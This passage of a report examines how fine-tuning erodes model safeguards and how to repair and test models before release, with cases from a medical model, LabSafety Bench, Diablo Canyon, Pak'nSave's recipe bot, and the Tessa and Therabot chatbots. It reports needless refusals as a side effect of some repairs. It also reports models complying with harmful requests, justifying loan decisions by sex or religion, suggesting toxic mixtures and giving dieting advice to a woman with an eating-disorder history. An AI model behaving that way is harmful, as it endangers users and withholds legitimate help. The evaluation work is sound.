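| Constrained retraining | The base model and the original training data | A new model, after hours of training |
| Unlearning | The fine-tuned model, with examples of what to forget and what to keep | A further-trained model |
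| Steering at run time | Sample harmful and harmless prompts, and control of the software that runs the model | The same weights, with adjusted internal signals |

The simplest patch, task arithmetic, takes a model with extra safety training, subtracts the same model without it, and adds a fraction of the difference to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

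Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model and $\alpha$ for the strength of the patch.

Seth and colleagues tried this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Training had cut its refusals on one test from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions barely changed. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the patch raised refusals to 72.0% and lowered the exam score by 0.6 points. At full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and the exam score fell from about 51% to 20.7%. SafeMerge, a more selective patch that adjusts only some layers, also raised refusals to 72.0% and slightly improved the exam score.

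The Canadian team found similar trade-offs with SafeLoRA, the method that pulls updates back towards a supposed safety subspace. For the larger Llama model trained on mathematics, the least harmful SafeLoRA version cut harmful replies from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. Another setting cut harmful replies to 3.2% and lost less than a point of accuracy. On the science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the larger Qwen model was less accurate and more harmful than the ordinary version.

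Constrained retraining changes the fine-tuning so that it does less damage. SafeGrad, for example, removes the part of each update that conflicts with keeping the model's refusals. With SafeGrad, the legal Llama model in the *SafeTune* comparison refused 93.6% of harmful requests instead of 51.9%, with no loss on the legal exam. But several other methods in this family hardly improved on ordinary fine-tuning. A hospital that downloaded a finished medical model can't use any constrained retraining method unless it has the training data.

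Unlearning trains the finished model against examples of unwanted behaviour, so someone has to specify the harm in advance. That is easier for bomb recipes than for subtly bad medical advice. In the worst case, a Llama model trained on computer code, unlearning raised the refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, well above the base model's 78.1%. This may be blanket refusal, which would also have passed every safety measure in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). Unlearning may also suppress the behaviour without removing it, and Seth and colleagues cite work in which light further training brought it back.

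Steering pushes a model's internal signals towards refusal while it generates text, without changing its weights. Seth and colleagues used it on a model for credit decisions. Steering strongly in the late layers badly damaged the model's performance, but steering more gently in the early layers did not lower the quality of its decisions.

The credit model is also a good reason to test models with prompts from the field where they will be used. After training on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate for harmful requests on general tests fell by only 4 percentage points. But on prompts designed to elicit unlawful discrimination, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and 96% of its replies justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion. Patching and steering together reduced that figure to 83%, which is still worse than the 67% before fine-tuning and would be unacceptable at a bank.

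### Cheaper repairs and needless refusals

Some repairs need very little data. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. *Lost in Refusal* added 47 of the base model's own refusals to the training data, five copies of each. This reduced the Korean damage more than SafeGrad did, but the model also refused more harmless requests. A clinic with a few thousand examples could try this in an afternoon, provided it counts those needless refusals.

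Two papers from November 2026 describe patches for models that other people have fine-tuned. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, start from the base model's refusal direction $r$, the direction in its internal signals that best separates harmful from harmless requests and controls refusal. They add it to a weight matrix $W$ as follows:

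$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \tilde{W}$$

$\tilde{W}$ is the part of $W$ that is most active when the model handles harmful prompts. The push towards refusal should therefore be strong for harmful requests and close to zero for other requests.

They tested the patch on five public medical, legal and financial models. On a medical Llama 2 model, it cut the success rate of harmful medical requests from 28.8% to 11.6% without changing the model's scores on two medical exams. On a financial Gemma 2 model, the success rate of harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, but on a financial Llama 2 model it fell by only 1.4 percentage points. The rate of needless refusals on 1,000 everyday instructions rose by at most 1.3 points.

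The same comparison casts doubt on SafeMerge, the patch that looked best in the medical case. Chhabra and colleagues found that it raised needless refusals by 15 points on average. *SafeTune*'s medical results don't show this increase because they cover only harmful requests and exam questions. The figure may not carry over, since Chhabra and colleagues used different models and were comparing a rival with their own method. Their everyday instructions were also an easy test. A mother's question about how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler sounds much more like a harmful request than a request for a recipe does.

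*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tests whether one patch can work for every model fine-tuned from the same base. Such a patch would suit a hospital that has no access to the training data. The researchers scored each model on harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. Across eight fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model, the patch raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points lost in fine-tuning, but three of the eight got worse overall. With four larger Qwen models, the safety score rose by 5.6 points, but needless refusals rose by 7.6.

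The scoring is less reliable than these decimals suggest. Three automatic judges labelled 275,966 replies, and all three agreed on only 22.4%. Using one judge instead of the majority sometimes changed the patch's average effect on safety from an improvement to a loss, so Han and Takahashi treat the size of the gains as a rough indication.

These mixed results bear on the dispute over whether safety occupies its own part of the weights. If it shares directions with other abilities, a patch that restores refusals will sometimes disturb those abilities, and nobody can predict in which models. For now, the hospital has to test a repair like any other change to the model.

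### A release procedure

The evidence supports the following procedure for a hospital or any other deployer:

1. Before testing, write down which results would stop the release. If a hospital runs seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%, and it will be tempting to explain away the real ones too.
2. Test the exact version that users will get, with its standing instructions, filters and temperature, and run the base model on the same prompts. At temperatures above zero, repeat the test several times.
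3. Use the language and format of the service. Hawkins and colleagues had native speakers review their machine-translated prompts and rewrite the bad ones, which is a sensible precaution for a clinic as well.
4. Use several tests. They should include harmful requests, harmless ones that sound alarming, and ordinary questions from the field with answers that a clinician has checked.
5. Have people read a sample without knowing which model wrote which reply. Two of the Korean readers in *Lost in Refusal* read all 53 prompts on which the judge's verdict had changed and 97 of the other 238. This puts most of the effort where the models differ but can still catch damage that the judge missed.
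6. If the model needs a repair, choose its strength on one set of prompts and check the result on another.
7. Repeat the tests after every change, including a new patch, a new system prompt or a retraining run on the same data, and keep the previous version in case the new one fails.

No single experiment tested this whole procedure, and most of the studies behind it used small models and measured the models' replies rather than injuries to users. Each step is included because leaving it out has already misled someone. For example, the English test missed the damage in Korean, and the general test missed the discrimination in the credit model.

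The reading in step 5 takes the most time. The 150 prompts produce 300 replies, which would take a clinician about ten hours at two minutes each. A smaller sample may not be enough to show a difference between the models. For *Lost in Refusal*, one researcher compared replies to 94 Korean prompts and marked one from the base model and five from the fine-tuned model as unsafe, a difference that chance could explain. A clinic that has only an hour or two should read the replies that could do the most harm, such as those about doses and emergencies, and should not present the result as an error rate.

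## Laboratory and nuclear plant safety: LabSafety Bench and Diablo Canyon

A clinic with little time to read its model's replies can first check those about doses and emergencies, because clinicians know that mistakes there injure people. A chemistry laboratory needs its own list of dangerous subjects, such as storage, ventilation and radiation. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2026) tests language models on such a list.

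The first part of the test has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of which include a picture. The researchers organised the questions around the rules of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and human experts verified the questions. The second part describes 404 realistic laboratory situations and gives no answer options. The model has to list the hazards in one task and predict the consequences of an unsafe action in another.

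LabSafety Bench tested 19 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best multiple-choice score, 86.55%, but the best score any model achieved at finding hazards was 67.85%. The proprietary models did well on the multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage over open models on the open-ended tasks. A laboratory that paid for a proprietary model because of its multiple-choice score might therefore get little extra safety for the money.

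Multiple-choice questions are easier partly because the options point to the hazard. If one of four options is to replace a frayed cable, the model doesn't have to notice the cable. Guessing also earns marks, and on the picture questions in *BEAKER* (2026), a test for laboratories where robots carry out the experiments, a program that always chose option B would score about 31%. A researcher who asks a model to check her plan gives it no options, so the hazard-finding score better indicates how much help she will get.

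### Newer models

These scores are out of date. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and nobody appears to have published results on this test for the leading models of late 2026. Those models would very likely do better, so a deployer should not quote 67.85% as the limit of what models can do now.

The closest recent evidence comes from a different and harder test, *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *LabOPBench* tested eight models on 756 open-ended questions with photographs, instrument readings and other records from real experiments. Most of the questions are about running an experiment correctly, not preventing accidents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6%. Newer models are already in use.

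People also found the questions hard. On a set of 100, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%. A model that scores this close to the PhD-level participants could be useful to a student as a second reader, but it would be a poor replacement for a supervisor, who knows the laboratory and can inspect the experiment in person.

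GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both tested and used as judges, which could have biased the scores. However, two experts rescored about a fifth of Claude's replies, and their average for each category differed from the automatic one by less than 1.5 points, so the scores are probably sound, at least for Claude.

### Which errors are dangerous

The simplest dangerous error is an omission. If a model lists four of five hazards, its answer looks helpful, and the reader cannot tell from it that the fifth is missing.

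A correct warning can also mislead. *PolyReal* (2026), a test of polymer science, describes a case in which large containers of flammable and toxic solvents sat on an open bench instead of in a safety cabinet. The model correctly warned of fire, but it cited equipment that wasn't there as evidence, such as a heating mantle (an electric heater for flasks). It probably invented this detail because safety texts often mention reactors and heating mantles together. A technician could waste time looking for the heater and overlook a real hazard. A judge that checked only the conclusion would mark this answer correct.

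In the three best models that Li and colleagues tested, the main errors were misreading the evidence and making recommendations that conflicted with it. When the researchers gave the models pictures from another experiment for the 100-question set, the average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The drop shows that the models used the pictures, but they still earned about half their usual marks with the wrong ones, so some of their answers must have been general enough to sound right in almost any laboratory.

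### When a high average hides one class of hazard

Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 200 questions, 20 of them about chemicals that react dangerously with each other. One question is where to store a bottle of concentrated nitric acid, and one option is the acid cabinet, next to the glacial acetic acid. The two need separate storage because nitric acid is also a strong oxidiser and acetic acid is flammable, so a leak could start a fire. A model that applies the rule that acids go together will choose the acid cabinet.

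If the model makes the same kind of mistake throughout that class, the results might look like this:

| Questions | Number | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible chemicals | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Everything else | 180 | 172 | 96% |
| All questions | 200 | 176 | 88% |

An overall score of 88% is higher than GPT-4o's multiple-choice score, yet this model gets four out of five questions about incompatible chemicals wrong. The average also depends on how many questions of each class the test happens to contain:

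$$\text{overall score} = \sum_c w_c\, a_c$$

Here $a_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$ and $w_c$ is that class's share of the questions. Questions about incompatible chemicals make up 10% of this test. If they made up 40% of the questions people ask in a storeroom, the same model would be right only about 65% of the time.

The example is invented, but real scores are uneven too. Zhou and colleagues found models were weaker on some classes of hazard than on others. In *LabOPBench*, models averaged 52.2% on materials science but 34.9% on the work that follows a chemical reaction, such as separating and purifying the product.

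A laboratory should therefore set a pass mark for each class of hazard when it writes down the conditions that would stop the release. It needs enough test questions in the classes that could kill someone. Even if a model answered all 20 questions about incompatible chemicals correctly, its true error rate on them could be as high as one in seven. A laboratory that can't write more questions can block the model from answering on that subject and refer people to the laboratory's storage chart.

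### Fine-tuning and retrieval in the laboratory

Zhou and colleagues improved a small model's performance by 5% to 10% by fine-tuning it on laboratory safety. Even if the best hazard-finding model improved by that much, it would still fail more than a fifth of the test. The laboratory would also have to retest the model's other safeguards after fine-tuning.

Retrieval often made the answers worse. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the University of Virginia, considers this one of the paper's most interesting results, because developers use retrieval to make models more reliable. One plausible reason is that a passage on the right subject can still draw attention away from the hazard that matters. For example, a page about gloves may match a question about storing an acid but not help answer it.

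This weakens the case for retrieval as the cheap and safe alternative to fine-tuning, because a deployer has to compare the model's answers with and without the documents before assuming the documents help. The people who run a nuclear plant can also let workers read the documents themselves.

### The document search at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon is California's last working nuclear power plant. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced in November 2024 that it would install Neutron Enterprise, a document-search system from the start-up Atomic Canyon. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, the plant's databases hold about 2 billion pages, and staff spend roughly 15,000 hours a year searching them. Investigating a problem with a single valve once took 181 working days.

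Atomic Canyon first tried commercial AI models, but they performed poorly on nuclear jargon. It then trained its own, called FERMI, on about 53 million pages of public records from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company did the training on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, where it had an allowance of 20,000 hours of processor time.

The FERMI models are not fine-tuned chatbots. They are sentence embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To search, the software converts the worker's question $q$ and each stored passage $d$ in this way and looks for the closest matches. Such systems commonly measure closeness by the angle between the two lists:

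$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, so a search for a valve by its ordinary name can find a record that uses only an abbreviation. This kind of model can return the wrong document but can't invent one, whereas a separate language model that summarises the search results can make things up. Richard Klafter, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, told the laboratory that such a model hallucinates when given the wrong content, which is why the company built the search first.

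PG&E introduced the system in stages. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) describes a first stage in which a few workers searched only public regulatory records. In the next stage, planned for the third quarter of 2025, PG&E would let more staff search and summarise the plant's own documents. The software runs on computers at the plant without cloud access, so that sensitive documents stay on site. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at PG&E, called it a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said he did not want AI running a nuclear plant "right now".

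### Who checks it

The worker who ran the search is the main check on its results. A summary may be wrong, but it doesn't change the original document, which the worker can open and read. Lauderdale argues that a failed search isn't risky either, because people can go back to the old databases and paper files.

That is true when a search returns nothing. It is less convincing when a search returns five of the six relevant reports, because the worker has no reason to suspect that one is missing. If the sixth describes an earlier failure of the same valve, the omission could affect a repair. PG&E could test for this with past investigations, where engineers already know which records mattered, by counting how many of them the system finds:

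$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{relevant documents that exist}}$$

Neither The Markup nor ORNL gives such a figure. Both report the hours staff spend searching, which is a good reason to want the system but doesn't show how well it works.

Outside scrutiny has been light. The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed body that inspects the plant, learned of the deal from the news. Its representative then took part in two fact-finding visits, and the committee called the use of AI "positive" and had no safety concerns at that stage.

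The NRC does not appear to have issued a public judgement on the system. Atomic Canyon briefs the regulator voluntarily, and Lauderdale told The Markup that he wouldn't claim an official relationship with it. In November 2024, the NRC's inspector general, Robert Feitel, listed planning for AI among the agency's nine major challenges. A month earlier, an NRC-sponsored report found fewer than 100 gaps in the agency's rules on AI, but no practical outside standards that could help fill them.

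Critics mostly worry about how the AI might be used later. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a non-profit that studies technology policy, accepted that AI could make a narrow document search more efficient, but doubted that its use would stop there. Dawn Addis, who represents the area in the state assembly, said she had unanswered questions about safety, oversight and jobs. State senator Scott Wiener welcomed the present use but wanted government to be better able to set standards before AI takes part in wider decisions. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, makes a stronger objection to a Chinese plan for AI control of reactors, arguing that nuclear safety requires transparency and today's large language models are opaque. That objection applies much less to a search tool, because a worker can read a document without knowing why the software chose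 it.

### Why a narrow task is safer, and how it widens

Restricting what a system may do is a safety measure in its own right. It limits the damage a wrong output can cause, and it gives the deployer a smaller set of errors to test for. PG&E doesn't have to show that its search tool would respond correctly to a reactor fault if the tool has no part in responding to one. The restriction works only as long as it holds, though, and each new use brings errors that the earlier checks may not catch:

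| Use | A possible error | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching records | A relevant report is missing | A second search by the old method |
| Summarising an instruction | A condition is missing | Reading the original |
| Drafting a procedure | A step is wrong | Review by an engineer |
| Troubleshooting | The suggested cause is wrong | Tests on the equipment |

The change from summarising to drafting is especially important because a worker can check a summary against the original instruction, but a newly drafted procedure is itself the instruction that other workers will follow. Reading it protects them only if an engineer has checked it against the plant's design.

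PG&E and Atomic Canyon expected wider uses from the beginning. In November 2024 their executives told Utility Dive that the system could eventually be used more directly in building and operating plants. Jordan Tyman, who oversees the project at Diablo Canyon, later told ORNL that the next step was to use the search tool in developing procedures, training and assessments.

In August 2026 Atomic Canyon offered a related product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to the whole US fleet. One of its two assistants answers questions about regulations and industry guidance, and the other finds reports of past events at plants and lets staff chat about the results. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that a troubleshooting assistant was in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. Axios' *The nuclear industry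 has a new AI tool* (2026) includes better-informed decisions and problem-solving by plant operators among NIVA's purposes. NIVA would still be advising a human, but on matters closer to running the plant than a search of public records is.

Nuclearn, a competitor, launched a language model for the nuclear industry in 2025 and credited it with solving a long-standing feedwater pump problem at a Texas plant (Oxford, 2025, *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations*). This success story comes from the vendor and includes no count of the model's errors. Nuclearn is now working with GSE Solutions to add AI to the simulators that train reactor operators, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*.

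Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October *IEEE Spectrum* article, which found that most of the 94 US reactors had accepted an offer of AI this year. Humans still oversee the language models from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon, which have no part in plant operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) that Lauderdale expects people to make the operating decisions for a very long time.

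Extending a tool that works well to new tasks can spare staff slower and perhaps less reliable methods. But people may take its good record at searching as evidence that it can troubleshoot, although nobody has tested it for that. A utility can guard against this by treating every new use as a new release, with its own tests and a named person who approves it.

### A recipe bot that relied on a warning

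Pak'nSave, a New Zealand supermarket chain, took much less care over a system it offered to the public. In July 2023 it launched the Savey Meal-bot, which suggested recipes for leftovers using only the ingredients customers typed in. Supermarket News' *AI Versus The Consumer* identifies the underlying technology as OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models.

Some users typed in inedible household products. The NZ Herald reported that the political commentator Liam Hehir got a recipe for an "aromatic water mix". The mixture would have given off toxic chloramine vapour, which some press reports loosely called chlorine gas. Other users got recipes for "poison bread sandwiches" and mosquito-repellent roast potatoes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe*.

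The supermarket promised to "keep fine-tuning" the bot, probably in the everyday sense of adjusting it. It also complained that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately. On the site, it warned customers that no human had reviewed the recipes and that it did not guarantee they were fit to eat, and it told customers to use their own judgement.

The supermarket had a point about misuse, since Hehir was testing the bot and knew what he was typing. But a deployer that lets the public enter anything should expect all kinds of input, including from children and people who don't know which cleaning products are dangerous together. Even users who read the warning and took it seriously had to check the recipes themselves. They had nothing to compare a recipe with, whereas a PG&E engineer who doubts a summary can open the document behind it.

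Pak'nSave had limited the bot to recipes but had not limited the ingredients. A supermarket already has a list of the foods it sells, and software that rejected everything else would have stopped Hehir's request before it reached the language model. This would not make every recipe safe, since undercooked red kidney beans can poison people. The supermarket would still have needed to test recipes made from ordinary food before the launch, especially those with ingredients that are dangerous raw.

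## Two mental health chatbots: Tessa and Therabot

The researchers who built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, restricted it much more than Pak'nSave restricted its recipe bot. They wrote its answers in advance, so Tessa could misunderstand a user but could not make up advice. But in May 2023 it gave weight-loss tips to a woman with a history of eating disorders, because the company that ran it had added a feature that generated new answers.

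Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built Tessa, with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). Tessa delivered a programme called Body Positive in eight ten-minute conversations. The programme drew on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, cited a randomised trial with 700 women, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*, a study of a different chatbot, cites evidence that Body Positive reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women with an average age of 21, and that it may prevent some eating disorders.

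In March 2023 Thompson told the volunteers on NEDA's helpline that the charity would close it after more than 20 years and "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. The helpline's workers had recently unionised. Fortune (2023) reported that NEDA denied any connection and blamed rising demand, long waits and legal liability. Fitzsimmons-Craft warned people not to expect from Tessa the open-ended listening the helpline had offered. Thompson later said that NEDA had made two separate decisions and never meant to suggest that Tessa could replace human contact.

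Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had developed an eating disorder in childhood, tried Tessa after hearing about the closure and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. According to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), an NPR report, Tessa soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also suggested weekly weighing and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down within 24 hours.

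### What Cass changed, and who knew

Cass, which makes mental health chatbots, operated Tessa. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that Cass made a "systems upgrade" in 2022. The upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new replies.

Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. NEDA said in a statement to Cheddar News for *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line* that the arrangement was to run Body Positive with "zero opportunity for generative programming". Both sides may have believed what they said, for example if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realised what those could include.

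NEDA had earlier warnings. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder organisation. Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips, advice she considered a clear example of diet culture. Someone quickly removed the wording. Rauws said it came from Tessa's prewritten script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If both are right, somebody had added lines to the programme after the researchers handed it over, so Tessa already differed from the tested version even without generative AI.

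Rauws also said that NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature early in 2023, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If his account is correct, someone at NEDA had seen a generated answer months before Maxwell did, but either did not realise it was generated or did not tell the chief executive.

Nobody appears to have been reading the conversations routinely. Ostroff and Maxwell, neither of whom worked for NEDA or Cass, found the two best-documented faults. In an email to VentureBeat, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, Thompson said that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had seen nothing like the diet advice before. In a statement to Vice, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), she gave a figure of more than 2,500. Neither figure is reassuring unless someone was checking Tessa's answers for bad advice.

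Thompson also said that Cass had noticed unusual activity that suggested an attack by malicious people or bots. An attack would not explain Maxwell's conversation, since she began with a question that any visitor might ask. NEDA could have kept a list of such questions, including several about losing weight, and put them to Tessa every week. This check would have required no technical staff or access to the software, and it would have had a good chance of exposing the new feature.

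### Evidence from an older version

Tessa was a scripted programme to which Cass had added a generative feature, not a fine-tuned language model. But a clinic that fine-tunes a model can make the same mistake of treating a trial of one version as evidence for another. The Body Positive trial supported using a set of prewritten replies with young women at risk of an eating disorder. It provided no evidence about generated replies, and little about people who had been ill for years, whom NEDA was now directing to the chatbot.

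The tested version had faults too. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that this version was purely rule-based, because its developers had also described a "proprietary AI algorithm". When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. That reply is inept and could hurt someone. Staff can at least delete a bad prewritten line once they find it, whereas a generative feature can produce the same bad advice in many different wordings.

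Woebot Health, another chatbot company, tested a similar change before releasing it. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 160 adults to the company's scripted chatbot or a version with generative features. Before the trial, testers posed as 42 invented users. Afterwards, two staff members read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question.

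Those rules were narrow, and all the researchers worked for the company. One reply that passed told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Users in both groups were about equally satisfied and felt about the same bond with the chatbot, so a company in Cass's position might have learned from such a trial that the upgrade was not worth the risk. Even a scripted chatbot can need a new evaluation when its setting changes. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports that the developers of JEM, a scripted chatbot about body image, surveyed users during its first six months of real use in the two countries.

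### How Dartmouth built Therabot

Therabot is a fine-tuned language model, and its developers have been much more cautious about releasing it. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, and Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, began work on it at Dartmouth College in 2019. Jacobson has estimated that more than 100 people put 100,000 hours into it.

Most of that work went into examples and safety. The team wrote dialogues simulating CBT sessions, with a psychiatrist and a psychologist taking part, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The dialogues showed the model which technique suits which problem. For example, the technique for someone who avoids parties out of social anxiety is exposure, in which the person faces a mildly frightening situation, finds that the distress passes, and moves on to a harder one. The team also wrote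 examples of how to respond in a crisis.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Falcon-7B and Llama-2-70B, on these dialogues. They used QLoRA, a variant of low-rank adaptation that saves memory by storing the frozen base weights less precisely. Jacobson explained the choice to fine-tune in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, an interview with Stephanie Hepburn for the online publication CrisisTalk. Most people who use AI for their mental health tell a general chatbot to act as a therapist, which he considers the least reliable way to get evidence-based replies.

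Training also taught Therabot to keep a professional distance. If a user writes that she loves it, Therabot should ask what makes her feel that way, as a psychologist might, instead of returning the affection. Its avatar is a robot, to remind users that they are not talking to a person.

In tests of earlier versions, more than 90% of replies followed good therapeutic practice, and the team used this result to justify a trial. The same rate would be a poor standard for a release, because a person who received 260 replies could still get more than 20 that did not follow good practice.

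### The trial

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They had recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app sent daily prompts for four weeks, after which people could keep using it without prompts for another four.

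Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among users at risk of an eating disorder. In all three groups, users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list after both four and eight weeks. However, the percentages overstate what Therabot achieved, because they compare users with their own earlier scores. People tend to join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and some would have recovered anyway.

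About 95% of the people with access used Therabot. They sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it. They rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients usually rate their bond with a therapist. Jacobson thinks this trust may be part of why Therabot helped, but it also gives people more reason to believe a bad reply.

### Crisis detection and the people behind it

The team spent two years on safety, according to Hepburn in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. A separate model screens users' messages for signs of suicide, self-harm, violence, and dangerous drug use or eating behaviour. It also estimates how clearly the person intends to act, since many psychiatric patients think about death without planning suicide.

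When the model detects a high risk, a red button flashes in the app. The user can ignore the button or use it to call emergency services, call a suicide helpline or text a crisis counsellor. The software also pages the research team, and a staff member calls or texts the user to assess the danger and arrange more care if necessary. Therabot keeps talking to the user in the meantime.

In the trial, staff monitored every message to and from Therabot in near real time rather than waiting for these alerts, because nobody had run a trial of this kind before. If a reply was inappropriate, a researcher contacted the participant to correct it.

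Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it had given medical advice. The safety interventions were needed even though the researchers had tried to exclude people at high risk. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, reports that the trial did not admit people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. A public service would have no such screening, or only a questionnaire that people can answer untruthfully.

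Staff made 13 corrections while users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so they corrected about one reply in 2,000. But only about 100 people used Therabot, so there was about one correction for every eight users. A clinic should probably pay more attention to the second figure, because one piece of bad medical advice can be enough to hurt someone.

Developers disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking during a crisis. Clare R, another chatbot in the review, refers the user to crisis services and blocks further use of the app. Woebot does not pass worrying messages to the language model and instead offers a list of helplines. Jacobson argues that some people in danger will talk to Therabot but won't answer a call, and that cutting them off would remove the only help they accept.

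His argument is a good one for Therabot, where a trained person was reading along and could telephone the user. It is much weaker for a deployer with nobody on call, because the user would depend entirely on generated replies when a bad one could do the most harm. A charity without such staff should use prewritten replies in a crisis and hand the user over to a service staffed by people.

### What the trial cannot show

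With 106 users, the trial could easily have missed a rare harm. Suppose that none of the $n$ people in a trial suffers a particular injury. The highest true rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 106 people, $p$ is about 2.8%, or one in 35. If Therabot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial of this size would include no such case about nine times out of ten, yet a service with 100,000 users would harm about 100 people. Researchers would need about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

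The trial also tested Therabot only together with staff who read the messages, so the results do not show what would have happened if the 13 bad replies had not been corrected or if nobody had followed up the 15 safety concerns. Heinz drew the same conclusion in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, saying that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

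Jacobson went beyond the evidence when he called the results comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so his comparison relies on other studies with other patients. A waiting list is easier to outperform than another treatment, because people on it get neither treatment nor attention and know it. In a letter to MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased* (2025), a psychologist complained about methodological weaknesses and researcher bias. The researchers themselves recommended comparing Therabot with other treatments, including in-person therapy of similar length.

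Such a comparison is feasible. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a study that compared a different chatbot with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list. After 12 weeks, distressed university students who used the chatbot had lower anxiety scores than those in group therapy. This is encouraging for chatbots in general, but Therabot's developers cannot claim the result for their own chatbot, just as NEDA could not claim the Body Positive trial's results for Cass's new feature.

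### Therabot since the trial

As of August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved studies, and Heinz could not say when, or whether, it would reach the market, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Two unrelated products are also called Therabot. One is a wellness app with mood tracking, and the other analyses uploaded chat logs for relationship problems. Someone who reads about the Dartmouth trial and searches for the name could easily download a product the researchers never tested.

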